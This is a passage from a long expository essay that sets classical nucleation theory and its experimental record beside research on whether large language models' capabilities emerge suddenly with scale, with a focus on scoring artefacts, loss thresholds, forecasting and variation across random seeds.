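We can also estimate the size of the critical nucleus from how steeply the nucleation rate rises with supersaturation. If the driving force rises by a small amount δ per molecule, the free energy of a cluster of *n*\* molecules falls by *n*\*δ. The critical size also shifts slightly, but this barely changes the barrier because the free-energy curve is flat at its peak. The barrier therefore falls by *n*\*δ, whatever the cluster's surface energy. Since the driving force is *kT* ln *S*, the slope of ln *J* against ln *S* is roughly *n*\*, a result called the nucleation theorem.

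In the water example *n*\* is about 65 at *S* = 4. The measured slope would be about 67, because the prefactor is proportional to *S*² and adds 2. Each 1% increase in supersaturation therefore nearly doubles the rate.

The theorem is useful because experimenters can apply it without assuming a surface tension for a tiny droplet. They measure the nucleation rate at several supersaturations and calculate the size of the nucleus from how steeply the rate rises. For water, Obeidat and colleagues found excellent agreement between sizes found this way and those from their own version of classical theory, which treats the inside of the droplet more carefully.

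### Where the barrier ends

Unlike the classical formula, some theories have a spinodal, where the nucleation barrier vanishes. One such theory starts from the van der Waals equation, which corrects the ideal-gas law for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. *Van der Waals' equation and nucleation theory* (Fletcher, 1992) examines it alongside classical nucleation theory.

Compressing a thin vapour raises its pressure. But below the critical temperature, the van der Waals equation has a range of densities, whose edge is called the spinodal, where compression lowers the pressure. If one region in that range becomes slightly denser than its surroundings, its pressure drops below theirs, and they compress it further. Density differences therefore grow by themselves everywhere at once, without a nucleus.

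For a van der Waals fluid at the same fraction of its critical temperature as water at 22 °C, the spinodal lies at a supersaturation *S* of about 10. At *S* = 10, the classical barrier for water is still about 16 *kT*, but nuclei already form at about 10²⁰ per cubic centimetre per second, so water vapour would condense before anyone could compress it that far.

The spinodal matters more in a mean-field model, where every part interacts equally with every other. Such a system has no small region where the new phase could start, so the barrier grows with the size of the system, and a large system stays in the old state until it reaches the spinodal. The change is then sharp because it happens at a fixed threshold, which waiting longer hardly moves, rather than for the reason given in the table.

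### The record for vapours

David Oxtoby wrote that nucleation theory is one of the few areas of science where agreement to within several orders of magnitude counts as a major success (quoted in Beneduce, Pinto and colleagues, 2025, *A Falsifiability Test for Classical Nucleation Theory*). This is a fair description for water vapour.

The theory predicts fairly well when droplets first appear. Sagan and colleagues filled a chamber with clean, moist nitrogen and let it expand suddenly, which cooled it and raised the supersaturation. They measured the vapour with a laser and counted droplets with a holographic camera. At an average temperature of 257 K (−16 °C), droplets clearly outnumbered the few remaining dust particles once *S* exceeded about 5. The classical formula gives one nucleus per cubic centimetre per second at about the same value of *S*.

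This test is weaker than it looks, because the rate is so steep that a large error in it produces only a small error in the onset. In the 22 °C example, a formula wrong by a factor of a thousand would misplace the threshold by only about 7%. Obeidat and colleagues say that the classical theory had a good reputation for many years because it predicted reasonable onsets, and that this changed when experimenters learned to measure the rates themselves.

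Those measurements showed that the theory usually predicts rates that are too low at low temperatures and too high at high temperatures, although it generally predicts the dependence on supersaturation well. The simplest version of the theory treats the liquid in the droplet as incompressible. Obeidat and colleagues instead calculated the pressure inside the droplet from an equation of state, which relates a liquid's density to its pressure. Their version predicted nearly the right temperature dependence for water between 220 and 260 K, but they still had to divide the predicted rates by 200 to match the data.

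The classical theory's errors are of a similar size when it is compared with simulations. Angélil, Diemand and colleagues (2015) simulated up to four million water molecules in *Homogeneous SPC/E water nucleation in large molecular dynamics simulations* and found that the theory overestimated the rate by a few orders of magnitude. Simulations have none of the uncertainty about what a real experiment contains, so the error must come from the theory or its inputs.

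The theory's predictions are much worse for argon, even though its atoms are simple and nearly spherical. *Crystal nucleation as the ordering of multiple order parameters* (2016) cites differences of up to 26 orders of magnitude between theory and experiment. In *Experimental Study of Condensation and Freezing in a Supersonic Nozzle*, the predicted rates were 11 to 13 orders of magnitude too low. *Testing the limits of the cyrogenic nucleation pulse chamber* reports deviations of up to 42 orders of magnitude at 64 to 66 K. The measured rates also differed significantly from an empirical correction for argon, so some of that gap may come from the measurement.

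### Why the rate can be wrong when the size is right

One obvious possible source of the theory's error is its use of a flat surface's tension for a tiny droplet. In *Origin of the Failure of Classical Nucleation Theory*, Merikanto, Zapadinsky and colleagues (2007) located the error more exactly by simulating clusters of different sizes and calculating the free energy needed to add one more molecule to each.

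The droplet formula was correct for water clusters of more than 8 to 10 molecules, and for clusters of more than 25 to 50 atoms with a simple attraction, which serve as a model of argon. It failed only for smaller clusters. For example, it assigns a surface energy to a single molecule, which is already part of the vapour and takes no energy to form.

The barrier is the sum of all the steps up to the critical size, so an error in the first few steps carries over unchanged to every larger cluster. This changes the barrier's height but not the critical size. A theory can therefore predict the critical size and the dependence on supersaturation well and still get the rate badly wrong. *Large scale molecular dynamics simulations of homogeneous nucleation* found this combination in argon-like atoms. At low temperatures, the classical critical sizes matched those obtained from the nucleation theorem,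 while a modified classical model gave rates up to nine orders of magnitude too low.

Correcting for the single molecule was enough in Merikanto and colleagues' water simulations because the remaining errors in the small clusters cancelled out. In the argon model, those errors added up to a further 13.6 *kT*, which changes the rate by a factor of nearly a million. The corrected theory came close to the argon measurements. For water, it reproduced the dependence on temperature, but the rates it predicted were two to three orders of magnitude too high.

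### Hard spheres and an unsettled gap

Colloidal hard spheres are plastic balls, typically about a micrometre across, suspended in a liquid. They barely interact except when they touch, and they crystallize when they fill a large enough share of the volume. This share, called the volume fraction, takes the place of supersaturation. Physicists like the system because they can simulate it almost exactly and see the individual particles under a microscope.

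When Gispen and Dijkstra raised the volume fraction of a simulated fluid from 0.528 to 0.537, the nucleation rate increased by a factor of about 50,000. The fluid crossed barriers of up to 28 *kT* unaided. The rates agreed very well with the predictions of classical theory. The inputs to those predictions came from an earlier study, which had placed small crystals in the simulated fluid and tracked whether they grew.

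Experiments disagree with both. At low volume fractions, crystals have formed up to ten billion times faster than the simulations predict. *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023) repeats a description of this gap as the second-worst discrepancy in physics, and says it is tempting to suspect an unrecognised experimental effect.

The gap has several possible explanations. *Heterogeneous versus homogeneous crystal nucleation in hard spheres* (2021) calculated how many crystals would start on flat container walls, and concluded that correcting for them could remove much of the gap. *Hard sphere crystal nucleation rates* (2022) argued that experimenters had measured how fast single-crystal regions form in the finished solid rather than how fast nuclei appear.

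Small errors in the volume fraction could also matter, because near the densities that Gispen and Dijkstra simulated, an error of 0.01 changes the predicted rate by more than five orders of magnitude. But the measured rates also depend less on volume fraction than the simulated ones do. An error that was the same at every density would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope, so it cannot account for the entire disagreement. *Colloidal Hard Spheres* uses the same reasoning to dismiss unequal particle sizes as the main cause. Nucleation on walls fits the shallower slope better, since a nucleus on a wall needs fewer particles.

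In *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres*, Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2025) used a microscope to track about 98% of the particles in their samples and counted the crystal-like clusters of each size. Rarer clusters have a higher free energy, so the counts give the lower part of the barrier. They also determined the volume fraction to within 0.0025, an error several times smaller than 0.01.

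At volume fractions up to 0.52, where most of the old disagreement lies, experiment and simulation gave the same free energies. At 0.53 and 0.54 they differed by about 1 *kT*, which would change the rate by a factor of less than three. Kürten and colleagues suspect that the volume fractions in the older experiments were wrong, because crystals were forming and particles were settling during the measurement. The new result covers only clusters below the critical size, so experiment and simulation could still differ higher on the barrier.

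### Ice

Ice nuclei are too small and short-lived for anyone to have observed a critical one in an experiment, but researchers can build one in a simulation. In *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation*, Sanz, Vega and colleagues (2013) cut balls of ice from a larger crystal, inserted them into supercooled water, and ran the simulation at several temperatures. A ball of about 7,900 molecules grew at 235 K and melted at 240 K, so it was critical at about 237.5 K, which is 14.5 degrees below the water model's melting point.

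A ball of 600 molecules was critical at about 30 to 35 degrees below melting, depending on the model. From these sizes, the team used the classical formulas to calculate barriers of 77 to 515 *kT*. They estimated the attachment rate from how much the size of a critical cluster changed over time. The resulting nucleation rates agreed with measurements within statistical error. At less than 20 degrees below melting, the calculated rate was so low that all the water on Earth would not be expected to produce one critical cluster in the age of the universe.

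Experimenters can measure the rate only between about 233 and 239 K, because warmer drops take too long to freeze and colder ones freeze too fast, so the comparison with measurements covers only that narrow range. The agreement is also not a test of the theory alone, because the theory's main input came from the simulated clusters.

*Direct Calculation of Ice Homogeneous Nucleation Rate* (2015) computed the rate by a different method and got a result about eleven orders of magnitude from experiment. When the barrier is 85 *kT*, a 9% error in the surface tension between ice and water is enough to produce that discrepancy. The theory may therefore describe freezing correctly but still be unable to predict a rate, because the surface tension isn't known accurately enough.

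### Routes with more than one step

Better inputs would not help if the new phase forms in a way the theory leaves out. Classical theory describes a cluster by its size alone and assumes that its density, structure and composition all change together. But when a crystal forms from a solution, the molecules can first gather into a dense liquid droplet and only later arrange themselves into a crystal inside it, so density changes before structure. *Non-classical pathways of crystallization in colloidal systems* (2016) reviews such routes in colloids.

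A two-step route can be faster than the direct one because each barrier may be lower than the single barrier between the old phase and the crystal. It also makes waits that are short relative to the average rarer, because both steps have to be quick. If the two steps take equally long on average and each has an exponential wait, a sample has only a 2% chance of finishing within the first tenth of the total average wait, compared with 10% for a single step with the same average. If one step is much slower than the other, the waits look exponential again.

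Beneduce and colleagues tested the assumption that a tiny nucleus has the properties of the bulk crystal. They designed a simulated mixture of two kinds of particle that can form three different crystals, all with the same free energy per particle. The crystals' surface energies were also equal, to within an error of about 3%, so according to classical theory the three should form equally often.

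They did not. In three sets of simulations, 108 runs produced one crystal, 32 produced the second, and 1 produced the third. The liquid next to every nucleus already had the local arrangement of the most common crystal, even when the nucleus was of another kind. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the liquid's structure helps determine which crystal forms.

The 3% uncertainty in surface energy weakens part of this result. The barrier depends on the cube of the surface energy, so a 3% difference would change a barrier of 15 *kT* by more than 1 *kT*, enough to explain why the first crystal was about three times as common as the second. It could not plausibly explain the near absence of the third, because the barrier would have to be about 50 *kT*, far too high for a simulation to cross without help.

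### Tests for nucleation in any system

None of these failures affects the basic pattern of a barrier, a critical size and a random wait, so someone who suspects nucleation in an unfamiliar system can test for that pattern without trusting the absolute rates. Most of the signs below have other possible causes, so a single sign is weak evidence.

1. The old state lasts, although the new one is more stable. Its properties should stay level during the wait instead of drifting towards those of the new state. There must also be separate evidence that the new state is favoured, since otherwise the system may simply be where it belongs.

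2. The system shows hysteresis. Any sluggish system lags behind a fast change, but its lag disappears if the experimenter goes slowly enough. With nucleation the gap between the rising and falling transition points narrows only a little, even when the change is many times slower.

3. Waiting times in identical samples are exponential, and doubling the volume halves the average. Fixed differences between samples produce too many long waits, while a route with several steps produces too few short ones.

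4. Small pieces of the new state dissolve and large ones grow. To test this, the experimenter has to insert pieces of different sizes, as Sanz and colleagues did with ice. The size at which half of them grow should shrink as the driving force increases. This is the most distinctive sign, because a system that is merely slow or random has no critical size.

5. A seed crystal above the critical size starts the change at once, but only under conditions where the new state is the stable one.

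6. The rate rises very steeply with the driving force. Many processes are steep, but here the slope of ln *J* should also give the number of molecules in the critical nucleus, and that number should match the one found by inserting pieces.

7. Fluctuations do not build up over the course of the wait. If they become larger and slower as the change approaches, the system is more likely to be near a continuous transition or close to its spinodal.

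## Do capabilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

The best-known evidence that capabilities appear suddenly comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of cases in 2022, many of them from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

One BIG-Bench test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The scores then rose sharply, at about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and 10²³ for LaMDA (68 billion). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance. The largest, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, scored more than 20% above chance.

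Some techniques also helped only in larger models. Writing out intermediate steps before answering helped only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Extra training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped those with about 100 billion.

The dispute is over whether these rises are as sudden as they look.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

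*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if all ten are right, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
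|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the model's per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 3 percentage points to the score, and the same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32.

The same arithmetic removes the late surge in the three-digit addition scores, which were 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The published scores rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size at first and 19 later, while digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13. The conversion is rough because some sums have four digits and a mistake in carrying can spoil two digits at once.

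Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a loss per token that falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, or (*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ with *a* and *c* positive. The exact-match score on *n* tokens is then

exp(−*n*(*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ).

In this formula, making the answer *n* times longer has the same effect as making the model *n*^(1/*a*) times smaller, so on a logarithmic axis a longer answer shifts the whole curve to larger models without making it steeper. Exact match can make a small model look incapable, but a steep rise later still requires the loss on that task to fall quickly. In the addition example, the loss per digit falls about twentyfold, from 1.5 to 0.07, while the number of parameters grows 29-fold. Average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why these models got better at digits so fast.

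Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores rose sharply for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

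They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions.

On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit when the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. This figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use these two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues add that with about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, some combinations could show a jump by chance.

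In their last test, they deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, for which they knew of no reports of sudden capabilities. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the count jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly with size, but their scores jumped when the team gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

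These experiments prove that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they can't show that this happened in every published case. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Capabilities that stay abrupt under other scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even at model sizes where the score was near chance. On the three of these tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the size where the score rose sharply. They rescored three written tasks with rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites such tasks, including one on the periodic table and one on phonetic spelling, as signs that some abilities may be truly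 emergent.

Scoring rules that give partial credit can still produce abrupt changes. BLEU, for example, compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer, and the total can be zero if no run of four matches. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a similar rule, ROUGE, and both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

Multiple-choice tests are a better check because the answer can be a single letter rather than a long string. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right option on MMLU, the set of questions on 57 subjects. This measure is continuous, but it also stayed at the level of random guessing before it began to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same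 on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Schaeffer and colleagues had reported the opposite for LaMDA on four BIG-Bench tasks, where the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

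Du and colleagues object that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, though neither model uses the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the answers.

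Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat this baseline on the four tasks. Their estimate assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options, which they inferred from the published values. If they are right, the smooth curve mostly shows models that can't tell right options from wrong ones becoming less overconfident. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together up to some model size, then separated as the score rose.

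Both accounts can be true of the same capability. Zhao describes a model that gradually learns several prerequisites and then combines them into a new mechanism, while the test records only the final pass or fail. The graph of scores looks the same with or without the new mechanism.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues also plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and scored them on 12 English and Chinese tests about every 43 billion tokens. On each test, the scores from all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most tests they did not when plotted against training compute.

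On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the model typically assigns a probability of 11% to the correct next token. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests are harder, but do not explain why such different tests share a threshold.

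A threshold in the loss can look like a threshold in size. If the amount of training data is fixed, the loss falls with the number of parameters roughly as *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)ᵅ, where *L*∞ is the part that no increase in size removes. It therefore reaches a threshold η at

*N* = *N*₀/(η − *L*∞)^(1/α).

A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it is trained on more data. Models with 6 billion parameters were still near chance on the four tests after 250 billion tokens, but the one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance.

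After the threshold, the scores climbed gradually. A continuous transition would produce a curve that is flat and then rises without a jump, whereas freezing is a first-order transition, which involves a jump. But each test averages over many questions, and jumps on individual questions at different model sizes could add up to a gradual climb.

Later work partly supports the idea of a loss threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) followed models as they learned to resume sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired the capability at about the same loss. In one setting, the smallest model acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

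The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on the same separate text. On both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second series rose above chance at a higher loss than the first. Two models that predict ordinary text equally well can therefore differ in whether they have a given capability.

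### Why a few model sizes cannot show a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues tested no GPT-3 models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap in size. If a score is near zero at the smaller size and 80% at the larger, it might jump at 50 billion parameters or rise smoothly across the gap. No statistical analysis of those two points can distinguish between these possibilities.

Training more models at sizes inside the gap would narrow the possibilities. If the score takes intermediate values at several sizes, that rules out a single jump. If it doesn't, the rise must happen between two neighbouring sizes, but it could still be smooth on a finer scale. The test also needs enough questions, because with only a hundred, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. It needs more than one model per size too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention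 Patterns* found that in some small models a capability appears with one random seed and never with another.

Each extra model size requires a complete training run, so researchers often have only a handful of sizes to compare. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) had four, and fitted a straight line because a more flexible curve might fit noise. Saving copies of a single network during training takes much less compute than training another size. The Pythia models, for example, come with 154 saved copies from each run. How sharply a capability appears is therefore easier to measure during training than across sizes.

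### Forecasting an onset from smaller models

If researchers can't see the shape of the curve, they can also test for suddenness by checking whether small models' scores predict the improvement. Once a few models score above chance, researchers can extrapolate a long way. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts across a thousandfold increase in training compute. Forecasting is much harder when every model scores at chance, because flat scores don't show when improvement will begin.

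Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models showed the same pattern of a flat stretch followed by a rise, but weaker models reached the rise. The more examples the team used, the weaker the model could be. They described each curve by

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's loss before fine-tuning, *B* the score at chance, *A* the slope of the rise and *E* the loss at which it begins. They then fitted the way *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*,

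*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*,

and extrapolated down to the few examples that a user would put in a prompt. That gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve using only saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later copies to measure how far ahead the method works. On MMLU and mathematical word problems, it could forecast the onset from models with about a quarter of the training compute, but on CommonsenseQA and a test of grammar it needed models with about half.

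A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. The team also studied APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems, and predicted that the ability would begin to appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to test this.

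Fine-tuning is somewhat like adding a seed crystal. A larger seed can grow in less supercooled water, just as a larger set of examples brings out the capability in a weaker model. But gradual learning would produce the same pattern, since extra examples can make up for a weaker starting point. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or reveals a capability that was already there.

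Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that performance on individual tasks is hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved along a smooth curve that fitted a simple formula. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or followed an S-shaped curve. Only the S-shaped curves resemble a capability appearing suddenly, so scores on a task can be hard to predict even when they don't jump.

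Lourie and colleagues also found that the shape of the trend can depend on who runs the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one research group's results and followed a clean trend in another's. The groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options.

More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network beat the usual S-shaped formula by 44% on average. Because the network uses earlier scores, this result doesn't show that it can forecast a capability that hasn't begun to appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier formulas on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

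The most successful forecasts predict when a capability will appear during training, rather than at what model size. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, monitored small networks for internal changes known to precede a capability and used them to predict when it would appear in each run. Howe fixed the prediction rule before applying it to two new set-ups. The capability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of one set-up and 9 of 10 runs of the other, with no false alarms.

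Howe then designed an artificial language in which the early sign was useful on its own. The sign appeared in all ten runs where Howe had blocked the capability, and the false alarms stopped only when the rule also required other parts of the mechanism to be present. This kind of forecast requires knowing how the capability works, which researchers seldom know for a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that curves fitted to small models give limited insight into larger ones, and that testing a model partway through training gives limited assurance about the finished model.

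### Successive commercial releases

New commercial models often do things their predecessors could not, but developers usually change the data, the training methods and the size together, so a new ability does not by itself show a threshold in size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more computer code and more languages, and from having numbers split into single digits.

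Thresholds measured in one model family can also disappear in another. At first, training on instructions seemed to work only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, despite using less training compute.

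Comparing many released models does not show the effect of size alone. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that developers' later training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable, and that this training mixes the effect of compute with that of a model's release date. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher has to train a series of models on the same data with the same methods.

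### Is a sharp rise emergence?

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence in complex systems requires a new and simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Their example is fluid dynamics, which describes water by bulk quantities such as pressure and ignores the position of each molecule. They write that "there is no requirement for discontinuity", and even a perfectly measured jump would not settle whether a capability is emergent in this sense.

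They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation that arises as parts are added, a rapid or discontinuous change that produces a new organisation, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of what was learned on one task to solve others. A sharp rise in a score does not meet any of these conditions unless something inside the network has reorganised.

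Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They do not count this as emergence, because ordinary polynomial regression can show the same behavior. They are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of a network's weights changes from one mathematical form to another where the error peaks.

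Havlík (2025) disagrees in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that the capabilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from the cooperation of many simple units and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of a single unit. In his view, the disputes over scoring and loss thresholds overlook this. He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a trained network as much as replacing all its starting weights.

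That sensitivity helps explain why a network's behaviour is hard to derive from its parts, but it applies equally to capabilities that arrive gradually, and it doesn't provide the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. In nucleation theory, the size of a droplet is such a description, because it determines whether the droplet will probably grow without the need to track the positions of all its molecules. A benchmark score measures what a network can do but doesn't identify the internal state that would determine what happens next, so it can't serve the same purpose.

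## Why training runs that differ only in random seed diverge

Most graphs of capability against model size show one trained model per size, so a low score may be due to the model's size or just to chance in that one run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to 250 copies of the same small network, each with a different random seed. At some sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes.

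### Two clusters of scores at one size

Their main test was adding long numbers. The team trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. To make this feasible, it had the networks write each answer backwards and gave them markers showing which digits belonged together. It varied network size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer, and trained 200 networks at each size. An attention head is a unit that weighs the other tokens in its own way.

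The smallest networks all failed. Scores split abruptly into two clusters at 3 layers, or at 2 heads per layer when the team varied the number of heads instead. Most runs at those sizes still failed, and the most common score jumped only in larger networks. Between those two points, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer. This loss changes continuously as a network improves, and the two clusters remained. The measure still depends on a single token per answer, a choice they made because errors are rare and averaging over all the tokens would hide them.

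In a second test, networks had to count from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 runs for each network size. Networks with one layer never succeeded on the longer sequences, however many heads they had, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the task requires a minimum capacity. But 250 runs without a success would also be unsurprising if the true success rate were as high as 1%, so the count alone doesn't show that one-layer networks can't succeed.

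In networks with four layers, the average counting score first fell and then rose as the number of heads increased. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Among successful runs, the average score rose throughout.

The team also drew conventional graphs, each connecting one run per model size, all with the same random seed. On the counting test, the graph for seed 93 showed a sudden jump, while the graph for seed 205 was nearly a straight line. But the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the runs in each graph are independent draws.

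### Multiple choice and grammar

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, the team started with already trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

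When MMLU questions made up 5% of the smaller model's training data, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. At 10% of the data, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or more, where 25% is the score for guessing. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level in every run with MMLU questions making up only 10% of its data.

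A score near zero is worse than guessing, so the model was not giving valid answers. The gap between the clusters therefore mostly reflects whether a model had relearned the answer format, not differences in knowledge. The loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak.

In the grammar test, networks had to turn statements into questions. For "the dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule moves the main verb's "can" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules fit every question in the training data, but only the correct one works on the test. With three layers, the scores of the 80 runs formed one cluster around 70%, while with six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

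A run that scores 0% here has already learned a rule, but the wrong one. The closest parallel in nucleation is a liquid that can form more than one kind of crystal. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis had already studied this task with 50 random seeds in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). Every run with stable test scores ended near 0% or 100%. The other runs swung between the two rules during training, which doesn't fit the nucleation picture of a one-way escape from a metastable state.

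### How one run per size creates an apparent threshold

Nucleation would give a simple account of the gradual rise in successes. Suppose a network has a constant chance λ per training step of acquiring a capability, and training lasts *T* steps. The formula for a droplet's waiting time then gives the probability of success as

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*).

The table applies this to four imaginary model sizes, with λ rising 30-fold from the smallest to the largest. The last column gives the chance that, if someone trains one model of each size, the model in that row and all larger ones succeed while all smaller ones fail.

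| λ*T* | Share of runs that succeed | Chance that a one-run series switches to success here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 23% |

The share of successful runs rises smoothly with model size, but a single run can only pass or fail. About 78% of series with one run per model size show a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump comes most often at the third size, but chance can move it to the second or fourth. In about 20% of series, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

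The apparent threshold also depends on the training length *T*, just as the apparent threshold for condensation depends on how long someone watches the vapor. Tripling *T* raises the smallest model's chance of success from 10% to 26%.

The addition results only partly fit this picture. If λ grows smoothly with size, the formula predicts the gradual rise in successes but not the abrupt appearance of a successful cluster at 3 layers. Successful runs also scored higher in larger networks, which the formula does not cover.

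It is also unclear whether more of the failed runs would eventually have succeeded with longer training. Zhao and colleagues trained every network until it stopped improving on the training data. The one-layer counting networks that failed were already almost perfect at the lengths they had seen, so further training on the same data would probably change them little.

### When the jump comes within a run

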